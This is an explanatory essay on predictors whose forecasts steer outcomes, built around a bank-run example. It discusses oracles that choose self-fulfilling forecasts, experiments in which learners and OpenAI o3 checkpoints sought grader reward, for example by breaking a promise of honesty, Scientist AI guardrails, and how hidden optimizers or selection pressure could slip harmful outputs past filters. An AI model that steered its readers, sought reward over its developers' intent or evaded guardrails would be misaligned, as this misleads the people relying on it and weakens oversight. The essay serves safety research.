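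If the first oracle's answer disappears, worried managers are also likely to ask a second one the same question. The first oracle would then do best by forecasting a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes describe a similar problem with two companies whose oracles forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if its own answer stays hidden but people read the other's, so the two answers are consistent with each other only at fixed points. With the bank's depositors, two such oracles could agree on 5% or on 99%. Asking both to forecast a world where oracles cannot exist would avoid this, but nobody knows how to train them to do that, and a forecast about such a different world might not be very useful.

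Armstrong and O'Rourke's second proposal, limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers, does not help the bank. The answer "99%" contains no persuasive argument or hidden code, but it still causes a run. They warn against this kind of question, where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

### Blocked gradients and selection from outside

Designers can also directly remove the reward for steering by treating the true chance of a run as a constant during training, even though it depends on the forecast. This deletes the term f′(p)(1 − 2p) from the slope and leaves 2(p − f(p)), which is zero at each fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues favour methods of this kind because they lead to honest forecasts without choosing between fixed points for any purpose. As with retraining, a forecast that starts above 48.5% will still end at 99%.

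Blocking the gradient controls only what gradient descent rewards. Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could start steering without it:

- The model contains a search, built in or learned, that compares possible predictions by their expected scores.
- Something other than gradient descent, such as economic competition, selects among models.
- A model trained on old data generalises to influencing outcomes once it can.
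- Developers stop using gradient-based training for powerful models.

The second route has some early experimental support. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small tests in which a learner could do its task properly or make its future task easier. In one, the learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so predicting zero for each was best for the current step. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other less variable at the next step. In the other test, a learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point in the next round, although its training was supposed to count only the current round.

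Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never sacrificed present performance for an easier future. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed both tests, even though the loss and the reward were unchanged, because the outer selection copied learners that did better over time, whatever the reason.

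A learner could also fail without this outer loop. In the prisoner's dilemma, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that usually repeats its last move will mostly cooperate after having cooperated, so cooperation coincides with high rewards even though it doesn't cause them in that round. Q-learning treated cooperation as the cause of those rewards. The same confusion between correlation and intervention made the bank's reassuring notice look dangerous.

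Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choice of articles changed users' interests and drove some users away. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, its mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed more. This extra shift appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner inherits the benefit of any steering, brought behavior in the small tests close to normal but did not work well for the recommender.

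These models were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers built the opportunity to steer into each environment. Still, the experiments show that the stated loss function is not enough to tell whether training rewards steering. A market could also select for steering. Suppose newspapers compare forecasting services by their Brier losses and drop the worst. A service that announces 99% and causes runs will outlast one that announces 5%, even if both trained their models only on old records.

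### Changing the score

A scoring rule is called proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The Brier loss is proper in this sense. When forecasts do affect outcomes, the best-scoring report may not even be honest. Setting the slope for a predictor's own data to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(2p − 1) / 2

If the true chance rises by 0.2 points for each point in the forecast and the best-scoring report is 90%, that report is 8 points too high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for smooth and randomly chosen reactions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the possible range. The bank's 99% is an exception because the depositors' reaction is flat there (f′(p) = 0).

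In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The report with the lowest expected Brier loss is 100%, although a run then follows only 94.6% of the time. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, so the errors were often large enough to matter.

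For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as designers like, as long as they know a limit on how strongly forecasts influence the outcome. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this guarantee must penalise errors very unevenly. If a one-point change in the forecast can shift the outcome's probability by at most one point, and the permitted error is 0.01, the rule they construct penalises a small mistake near a probability of two thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as one near a half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even with two, the rule favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so the bank might get an honest forecast of 99%.

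One could instead ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision, as a guardrail does when it compares releasing an output with abstaining. This removes the influence that passes through the decision, but it rewards the predictor for influencing which decision is made. Suppose a bank's notice would cause a run with 99% probability, while silence carries a 30% risk. Honest forecasts differ by 5.44 in log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks the notice. The predictor is then scored on its forecast for silence, with an expected Brier loss of 0.21. If it instead reports 99% for both options, the difference is zero, the guardrail releases the notice, and the expected loss falls to 0.0099. The forecast for the notice was accurate, and nobody can check the false forecast for silence because the bank published the notice.

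Keeping the forecasts from depositors does not prevent this, because the guardrail itself reacts to them. Hudson cites Othman and Sandholm's 2010 proof that no scoring rule for a single predictor can both treat all outcomes alike and always let a decision maker pick the best option.

Hudson's solution makes two or more predictors compete by scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If the bank's second predictor is honest, the first can't raise its score with a false forecast. If the notice goes out, both have forecast 99%, so each scores zero. If the guardrail blocks the notice, the first predictor's false forecast for silence scores worse than the second's honest one. Making the world more predictable improves both predictors' accuracy equally, so it raises neither score. The commenter on the LessWrong post similarly suggested comparing a predictor's loss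 with the lowest loss any model could achieve in the same world.

Hudson proves that this competition lets a decision maker find the best option, and that any rule that achieves this while treating all outcomes alike must be zero-sum. Such incentives for honesty are therefore unlikely to arise by accident. The main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that the decision maker picks the most attractive option, which is slightly different from what a guardrail with a threshold does. The basic version of the competition also gives only a weak incentive to be honest about options that nobody takes, and the guardrail needs good forecasts for those options as well as the ones that are taken.

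Hudson tested the method with small networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let training reward the networks for influencing the decision. Without competition, their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but much less accurate across all actions, and the user's benefit stopped growing. Networks in zero-sum competition kept improving on both measures. In a second experiment, Hudson compared ways to train networks that had already learned to steer the decision to stop doing so. Blocking the gradient reduced steering, but competition between two different predictions from the same network reduced it faster and by more. The method has not yet produced the same results on real-world data.

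### Reward-seeking in models trained by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning is closer to the second target, because it usually rewards a model for the results of its own actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models trained this way do what their developers intend or what they expect their grader, the program that scores their work, to reward. Both kinds of model behave identically when what the developers intend matches what the model expects the grader to reward.

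To test whether a model follows the wishes of its graders or its developers, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that graders reward one behaviour while developers prefer the opposite, and the other copy read the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then compared how the two copies behaved. On short coding tasks, the method gave the right answer for three test models that the researchers had trained to please a known party.

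They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said graders reward completion | Broke it when documents said graders reward honesty |
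|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. The tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run on 14 coding evaluations, which measured harmless habits such as the choice of quotation marks. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change. Training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

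This gives the LessWrong post's argument some support that it lacked in 2022. The documents described preferences that the grader had never had, and the later model still adjusted its behaviour to them, so it had apparently learned something more general than a list of rewarded actions. A predictor that had learned to seek good scores in the same general way might use its influence on depositors as soon as it had any.

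The evidence is indirect, however, because none of these tasks involved forecasting, and the results apply to versions of o3 without safety training. Reinforcement learning also doesn't have to reward steering. If designers use it to train a forecaster on questions whose answers are already settled, its forecasts can't change the outcomes, so it is rewarded only for accuracy. The model they start from is a greater concern, because forecasting bots typically run on general-purpose language models, which may have learned to seek rewards in earlier training on other tasks. The commenter's objection about gradual correction is weaker here, since the tendency could exist before the first forecast.

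No one seems to have published a test of whether language-model forecasters steer. One could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by teaching one copy of a forecaster that the public reads its answers and another that they stay sealed until the question is settled. A difference between the copies' forecasts would not be enough to show steering, because an honest forecaster should also account for its readers' reactions. The test would need questions like the bank's, where a forecast of 5% is accurate whether or not anyone reads it, but a forecast of 99% is accurate only if people do. If the sealed copy answered 5% and the public copy answered 99%, the public copy would be choosing the forecast that scores better even though 5% would also have been accurate.

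## Scientist AI: training a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Ordinary training might produce a forecaster that steers its readers. Scientist AI, the design whose guardrail screened the bank's notice earlier, is the most developed attempt to prevent this by changing the training. It challenges premise 4, the claim that search or selection strong enough for effective screening carries the risks of a goal-directed system. Bengio and colleagues accept that a useful predictor must forecast consequences well, including those of its own answers, and model people who scheme. They argue that this is safe if training never gives the predictor a stake in outcomes and if every choice based on its forecasts is made in separate code that people can inspect.

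The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. A few months earlier, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had described Scientist AI without equations, and the 2026 paper adds the mathematics.

### Turning text into evidence

A language model trained to continue human writing learns facts, but also how people persuade, flatter and protect themselves. Scientist AI's data preparation, called contextualization, is meant to separate the two. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements enter the data as plain facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said it, where and when. For example, a press release headed "The bank is sound" becomes "The bank's press office wrote on 3 March that the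 bank is sound", which is true even if the press office's claim is false.

Whether the bank really is sound becomes a latent variable, which the data do not contain and the predictor has to infer. Suppose nine banks in ten are sound. A press office would call its bank sound 99% of the time if it were and 95% of the time if it were not. For an outside auditor, the figures are 95% and 20%. The press office's statement raises the probability that the bank is sound from 90% to 90.4%, while the auditor's raises it to 97.7%. LawZero gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. Ordinary training would push a model towards repeating them, but with contextualized data each new claim is mainly evidence about the people who make it.

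Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualization must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm. They also assume that a sentence such as "the bank is sound" keeps its ordinary meaning when the predictor treats it as a possible fact. Outside science, few records have the factual form, so the predictor must learn that meaning from how claims, measurements and contradictions relate to one another.

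### A target fixed by the data

The predictor, Q, takes a question y and a context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its training target is the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

where D_n is a fixed set of n records and P₀ is the prior, a set of starting weights over causal models of the world that favours models with short descriptions. The training loss is zero only if Q matches P_n on every question. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because they depend on the prior, the data and the range of models considered, and not on what anyone wants to happen. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

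Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so a neural network approximates it, sometimes with help from an "Explainer", a trained component that proposes latent statements such as "rumours about the bonds are circulating". Q assigns the statement a probability and averages over the cases where it is true and where it is false. If there is a 20% chance of rumours, and the probability of a run is 11% with them and 1% without, the overall probability of a run is 0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 1% = 3%.

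The Explainer therefore makes much of the choice about what to think about, which was the subject of the attention argument. LawZero argues that the Explainer needn't be neutral, because a neutral estimator assesses whatever it proposes. That would be right if Q's probabilities were perfectly consistent, since averaging over any latent statement would then give the same 3%. But an Explainer improves forecasts only because a real network's probabilities are somewhat inconsistent, and this inconsistency means that the choice of statements changes the forecast. An Explainer that mostly proposed reassuring statements could lower the forecast risk of a run, so its training matters too.

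### Training without feedback from outcomes

Consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its deployed predictions. Bengio and colleagues apply this principle to the loss, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network. The bank's developers may train the predictor on records of past bank runs. But they may not score Monday's published forecast on Friday and use the score to adjust the predictor or choose between versions. They may add Friday's events to later training data as ordinary records.

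These rules remove the term in the bank's training slope that rewarded steering. They also forbid the kind of outside selection that made learners steer in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Because Scientist AI is supposed to start from random weights rather than an existing language model, it would not inherit a reward-seeking tendency from earlier training.

Following the rules may be hard once the predictor is a product. A bank whose guardrail failed to prevent a run will want a different guardrail. If suppliers then develop only the predictors with good records in use, they are again selecting predictors by outcomes. Bengio and colleagues forbid this, but nothing in the network enforces the rule, so only developers can.

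LawZero holds that a classifier has no goal if its training simply rewards assigning high probability to what happened, but that even giving double weight to one kind of outcome builds in a preference. If bank runs counted double in training, a predictor would score best by reporting a true risk of 3% as 5.8%. A bank that wants to be cautious should therefore lower the guardrail's threshold and leave the forecasts unchanged.

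Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them should not change how the predictor is trained. To illustrate the symmetry, they describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of a move up equals the probability the predictor announces, provided it is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the number to +10 by announcing 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, without making an inaccurate forecast.

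A predictor with the symmetry cannot steer this way. If it announces 75% at +5, it must announce 25% at −5, its mirror image, whereas the steering predictor announces 75% at both. But it could still drive the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on how many equally likely alternatives the predictor's questions can express. Bengio and colleagues call this caveat critical but do not analyse it. Calm and a bank run are not obviously mirror images, so the symmetry may protect depositors very little, and they would depend mainly on the ban on rewarding consequences. Exactly how the ban and the symmetry are related is a question for future work.

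### Answers as interventions

A predictor with no stake in the effects of its answers still has to forecast them. Scientist AI's predictor would learn to estimate Q(y | x, do(answer = q)), the probability of y given x if the system releases the answer q. For example, announcing a 99% risk that a bank will fail can change the forecast of what depositors will do next, but not the estimate of what was in the bank's books before the announcement. Without the do-operator, the predictor might treat its own answer as evidence that the bank was already in trouble.

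The predictor answers such questions for different values of q, describing how depositors would react to each possible announcement. A separate program, the scaffold, chooses the announcement by looking for a fixed point. If it finds several, it picks one using an explicit rule that people have audited.

That rule matters a lot for the bank, whose fixed points were 5%, 48.5% and 99%. LawZero's overview suggests that the rule could ignore consequences, for example by picking the answer that commits least about the future. Here that would be 48.5%, which leaves the bank with an almost even chance of a run. The later paper lets the scaffold choose the answer with the lowest forecast harm, which is 5%. This protects the bank, but it means selecting by outcome, so the design's safety depends on keeping that selection simple and visible.

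All of this requires good forecasts of the consequences of answers the system never gives. LawZero calls ensuring their accuracy an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

### What the guardrail compares

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of the guardrail's rule. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction" instead.

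The rule also needs the risk of harm if the system stays silent, which the example leaves out. If that risk is 10%, answering raises the log-odds of harm by 1.35, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks the answer. If the user is so determined that the risk under silence is 20%, the increase is only 0.54, and the same guardrail allows the answer. Designers who find this unacceptable need a lower threshold or an additional ceiling on total risk.

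Small increases can also add up. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, far below the threshold. If these effects accumulate, a hundred answers raise the log-odds by 5, which turns a 1% risk into a 60% risk. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, for the whole deployment. Their safety argument assumes that the honest posterior would stay within this limit with the guardrail in place. They leave how to divide the limit among individual answers to future work.

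### The safety bound

Training involves chance, because it starts from random weights and draws data in random order. It might therefore produce a predictor that lets harm through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. The honest posterior P_n supplies the probabilities for this comparison. They then sort all possible predictors into loss bands, so that predictors in the same band have almost the same training loss. Two numbers determine the bound:

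- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

The theorem holds at every step of training:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The bound holds because the dangerous share of each band was at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad. Each band's dangerous share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the overall probability, which is an average over the bands. Some invented values show what the bound can and cannot rule out.

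| R_shell | C_bad | Bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | One in a billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁰ | 1% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹² | 100%, so the bound is empty |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100%, so the bound is empty |

In the empty rows, the theorem would hold even if training produced a dangerous predictor every time. Whether the theorem rules this out depends on the size of the two numbers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

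They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the dangerous share would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

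If the errors are not independent, however, the share could be far larger. Neural networks use the same internal features for many questions, so one flaw can cause many errors. If one predictor in a thousand underrates the harm of gradual flattery, that flaw could cause all 10,000 misjudgements, in which case R_shell would be at least 0.001.

An appendix to the paper replaces independence with geometry. Suppose a predictor answers d = 1,000,000 questions, and serious harm depends on its errors on m = 10,000 of them. In the simplest version, where errors point in random directions, those questions receive 1% of the total squared error on average. The chance that they receive at least a share v is no more than

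exp(−(d/2) × D(v, m/d))

where D is the measure used earlier to compare Model N with Model M, now with natural logarithms. If danger requires half of the total error to fall on those questions, the chance is at most about e⁻⁸⁰⁷⁰⁰⁰. If it requires only 2%, the limit is about e⁻¹⁹⁵⁷.

Both numbers are tiny, but the full bound adds corrections to the exponent for the number of different harmful patterns, any bias in the random starting weights, and accidental clues that lead training towards dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues expect the terms for patterns and clues to grow with m and not with d. If the corrections total 5,000, they barely affect the first case, but in the second the bound becomes e³⁰⁴³, which is too large to rule anything out. The argument is therefore strongest if a dangerous predictor has to concentrate much of its error on questions about harm. Bengio and colleagues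 have not formally shown that R_shell is small for any specific scenario.

People who accept the weak reading of premise 2 can state their disagreement as a claim that R_shell or C_bad is large. R_shell is large if dangerous planners are fairly common among the rare networks that predict well, and C_bad is large if training finds such planners far more often than chance would. Sampling random networks and counting the planners would not settle the question, because random networks almost never predict well.

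For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper offers a simpler result that doesn't rely on C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, and deploying it becomes as safe as deploying the posterior. This result does not guarantee the safety of a predictor that stops training before reaching that limit, as all real predictors must. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had already argued on similar grounds that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer.

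### What the argument assumes and leaves out

The case for Scientist AI depends on the two numbers and on several assumptions that Bengio and colleagues either argue for or require. The bank shows how each assumption could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail at the bank |
|---|---|
| Nobody has designed the prior or the data to cause harm | A speculator plants records that make the honest forecast favour a harmful notice |
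| Causes that operated in the past also govern the future | A new payment system makes withdrawals spread in a way no earlier run did |
| Factual sentences keep their intended meaning | "Sound" comes to mean "described as sound by most sources" |
| The predictor approaches the honest posterior on the questions people ask | The data contain few crises, so errors about crises persist |
| The honest posterior stays within A_safe | Many acceptable answers together cause a run |

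The argument covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, hostile queries and interactions between several predictors. It also takes the definition of harm as given. Bengio and colleagues say a definition that withstood strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own, but they think a guardrail can work with a less perfect one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

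The most important exclusion is the safety of agents built on the predictor, because LawZero wants people to use it with agents. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a scaffold that plans and proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and other code compares these estimates with fixed limits. Lu and Bengio also add independent checks, restricted permissions and monitoring, so they do not treat the predictor as sufficient protection.

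People could also remove the protections. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, acting on the answer and telling it what happened. The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, which discusses an earlier harm bound, concludes that keeping such a predictor free of scaffolding is a governance commitment, not a property of the system.

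### Hidden optimizers and unreported beliefs

Training that never rewards steering might still produce an inner optimizer. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound holds however the optimizer arises. To cause serious harm, the optimizer would have to make many coordinated errors on the guardrail's questions. Predictors that do this should be rare within any range of training loss, and the training loss would also penalize each error.

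This reply is weakest for this kind of predictor, because an inner optimizer is a single mechanism that could coordinate thousands of errors, so we can infer little from the number of errors about how rare the mechanism is. The training penalty for deception may also be tiny. Suppose questions about harm make up 1% of the training weight, and the optimizer answers falsely on one in a thousand of them, giving 0% where the honest answer is 20%. Under the Brier loss, its average loss rises by 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.2² = 0.0000004. A system that deceives rarely enough would therefore incur almost no extra loss, although Bengio and colleagues describe coordinated deception as high-loss behaviour.

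Another objection is that a model may contain information its answers don't reveal, so honest-looking answers prove little about what it has learned. Researchers call recovering this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI partly addresses the problem by making the Explainer write its reasoning as sentences, each with a probability from Q. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would make those probabilities inconsistent, which training penalizes. People could also check the explanations for hidden agents.

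Bengio and colleagues concede that this does not fully solve the problem, because a network may contain beliefs that no sentence in its language expresses. They answer that using such beliefs to cause harm would still take coordinated errors. The risk therefore still depends on the size of R_shell and C_bad. Requiring written explanations should make crude deception harder, but it cannot replace evidence about those two numbers.

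### Gathering information and keeping up

A system that never acts may learn too little about causes. Records alone often fit several explanations, as they did when reassuring notices coincided with bank runs, and an experiment is the usual way to find out which one is right. Scientist AI can learn from experiments that other people have run, from the order of events, and from what people write about causes, but this may not be enough to predict the effects of a new kind of notice.

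In that situation, the predictor is supposed to stay uncertain. LawZero explains that if two theories fit the evidence equally well, Scientist AI averages over them and has no drive to test them. Suppose a new notice carries a 1% risk of a run under one theory and a 30% risk under the other, while silence carries a 5% risk. The average risk for the notice is 15.5%, which is 1.25 higher in log-odds than the risk for silence, so the guardrail blocks it. The guardrail will keep blocking such notices, even if they are harmless, until someone else tests the theories.

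Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold or people can gather the information. The scaffold may search databases or run programs, as long as this improves the answer to the current question and never trains the predictor to influence the world. If a trained component chooses the searches, it must be scored on the predictor's accuracy. Their safety argument does not cover training the predictor on feedback from its own actions. The bank can therefore have a system that gathers information, but the guarantee does not cover the component that chooses what to look for.

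It is uncertain whether such a system could compete with ordinary AI. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that the approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. The 2026 paper argues that a good Scientist AI predictor would retain the information that language models use to predict the next word, given the same data and computing power, but it treats this as an engineering requirement that nobody has yet tested. Starting from random weights gives up the money and work already invested in existing models, and a system may learn things by acting that it could not learn by reading. If Scientist AI needs much more computing power to reach the same ability, companies under competitive pressure may not choose it.

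### When a classifier becomes a player

LawZero describes a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A commenter on the forum announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected to the same example, arguing that one could train an AI only to classify chess moves by quality, and it would become an agent as soon as somebody labelled its outputs "moves".

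The chess player that Ruoss and colleagues built is nearly this system. The short program attached to its predictor compared the moves and picked one, which is more than a change of label. But the program was so simple that we learn little about the whole player's safety from calling the network a predictor. The comment therefore supports Bengio and colleagues' decision to keep the choosing in separate code, but it also shows that their guarantee covers little of the finished system.

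The commenter also thought that the distinction between Scientist AI and reinforcement learning would not hold in highly capable systems. Another participant answered that training falls on a spectrum. A system at one end takes many actions every second and is trained on a company's share price over several years. A system at the other end is scored directly on its answers, not on what they cause. The participant accepted that an agent could arise by accident even at the safer end, but saw no reason to think this equally likely across the spectrum. That claim is more modest than the safety bound, and the evidence from reinforcement learning and outside selection already gives it some support.

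Another criticism in the same discussion was that several world models might fit the data, so a very capable system could choose the one whose answers suited it. The 2026 design limits this choice by requiring an average over all models, weighted by the prior and the evidence. A network that only approximates the average could still give some models too much weight, and this bias would be hard to detect if nobody could compute the correct average.

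### Whether anyone has built one

As of late 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published a test of a trained Scientist AI predictor. In March, it said the work was underway and that it planned to test each component at increasing scale. In late November, its research page featured the March overview, the 2025 paper and a study of whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal states. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

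Several of the assumptions can be tested before then. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether a predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X", and whether its answers stay the same when a question is reworded or translated. They also suggest retraining an existing language model with the new loss and contextualized data, which could show whether the method makes it more accurate or safer than ordinary training. To test the safety bound, researchers could train many predictors from different random starts and search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would show that R_shell is not small. A search that found none would not confirm that it is small, because it might have missed some.

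## How much steering a filter on predicted effects applies

Scientist AI moves the choice of outputs out of the predictor and into separate code, which still selects among them. According to premise 3 of the objection, a filter that releases only outputs with acceptable forecasts selects outputs by their outcomes, as a planner does. This is true of every effect-based filter, so the important question is how much selection a filter applies. *Dreams of Friendliness* measured an optimization process by how small a target it can hit, and a filter's selection can be measured the same way.

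### Four uses of the same forecasts

Recall the bank's three drafts: a bare announcement (70% of drafts, with a 20% chance of calm), a detailed notice (25% and 50%) and a false government guarantee (5% and 98%). The bank could use these forecasts in four ways:

- Veto once: check one draft, and publish nothing if it fails.
- Redraft: ask for new drafts until one passes.
- Best of N: write N drafts and publish the one with the best forecast.
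- Search without limit: find the best possible notice, however unlikely the drafting system was to write it.

For each notice a procedure publishes, we divide its probability under that procedure by its probability when nobody checks anything. The average base-2 logarithm of these ratios measures selection in bits. One bit corresponds to notices becoming twice as likely, and ten bits to about a thousand times as likely.

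A single veto followed by silence applies no selection towards any notice, because it never makes one more likely. Redrafting does. If a share q of drafts passes, each passing draft becomes 1/q times as likely, so the selection is

log₂(1/q)

A filter on predicted effects applies 1 bit of steering when half the drafts pass and about 10 bits when one in a thousand does. A veto also turns into redrafting if managers ask for a new draft the next morning.

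For best of N, rank all possible drafts on a scale v from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A random draft is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of N lands at v with density N·vᴺ⁻¹, because the other N − 1 drafts must all land lower. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

ln N − (N − 1)/N

in natural units, which one divides by 0.693 to get bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper limit. The true figure is lower when single drafts are common enough to come up repeatedly.

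| Number of drafts (average for redrafting, fixed for best of N) | Redrafting until one passes | Best of N, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 bit | 0.3 bits |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 8.5 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 18.5 bits |

A filter that redrafts applies slightly more selection than best of N for the same number of drafts. Since everyone would call best of N a planner, critics are right that redrafting is a form of planning.

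Two methods can apply nearly the same number of bits and still differ in how often they publish a given draft. Suppose the bank's filter requires at least a 40% predicted chance of calm. The detailed notice and the false guarantee pass, so q is 30% and redrafting applies 1.74 bits. Best of ten applies 1.75 bits, but it publishes the false guarantee 40% of the time, compared with 17% for redrafting. This is because the filter treats all passing drafts alike, while best of ten picks the draft with the highest predicted chance of calm. An unlimited search publishes the false guarantee every time, which takes 4.3 bits.

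A filter is thus a weak planner when most drafts pass, and a stronger one as passing drafts get rarer. Its effect also depends on the system that writes the drafts. If that system imitates a press officer, ten bits of selection produce the sort of notice the officer would write once in a thousand attempts. If the system has already picked the best of a million candidates, it has applied up to 18.5 bits of selection before the filter runs. A filter that then passes 81% of its drafts adds 0.3 bits, so any danger comes almost entirely from the drafting system.

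### How selection finds the predictor's mistakes

The false guarantee passed because the bank's filter checked only for predicted calm. Even with a better definition of harm, some harmful drafts will pass because the predictor predicts their effects incorrectly. Suppose 10% of drafts are harmful, and the filter passes 2% of the harmful drafts and 90% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it releases 2 harmful ones and 810 harmless ones. About 0.25% of released outputs are then harmful, about one-fortieth of the share among drafts.

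This result assumes that the drafting system has not learned what the filter misses. Suppose the bank retrains the drafting system on the notices that passed, and the filter always gives the same decision on the same draft. The retrained system writes only notices that pass. The harmful share is still 0.25%, but the filter no longer removes anything, and managers who see a 100% pass rate may think the system has become safe.

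If training also rewards the system for keeping money in the accounts, the harmful share can grow. Suppose misleading notices do this so well that each round of training doubles the odds of a harmful draft against a harmless one. If the odds start at 1 to 405, more than half of the released notices are harmful after nine rounds, and every one of them has an acceptable forecast.

Strong selection can cause a similar problem without training. Suppose the predictor is wrong about one draft in a thousand, forecasting almost no risk of a run when the true risk is 50%. It is accurate about the rest, whose risks are spread evenly between 1% and 5%.

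| Procedure | Share of published notices that the predictor misread | True average risk of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the first draft | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Best of 8 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 32% |
| Redraft until the forecast is below 3% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Redraft until the forecast is below 1.01% | 29% | 15% |

Eight is the best number of drafts here. Each draft beyond the eighth adds more risk from misread notices than it removes by finding safer notices. A filter that is too strict also adds more risk than it removes. With a threshold of 1.01%, few drafts pass on an accurate forecast, so misread drafts make up a large share of those that pass, and the bank would be safer with no filter.

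*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The paper proves that as N grows, the true quality of the selected output changes direction at most once. Its method for finding the turning point uses examples with known true scores. For the bank, that would mean knowing which notices had caused runs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that performance often rose and then fell in earlier experiments.

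How much an error can grow depends on how selective the filter is. Let ε be the predictor's typical error on unfiltered drafts (the square root of its mean squared error). A standard inequality limits the average error on the drafts that a redrafting filter releases:

average error after filtering ≤ ε / √q

If ε is 1 percentage point, the limit is 1.4 points when half the drafts pass and 32 points when one in a thousand passes. These limits are for the worst case, in which the errors fall on exactly the drafts that pass.

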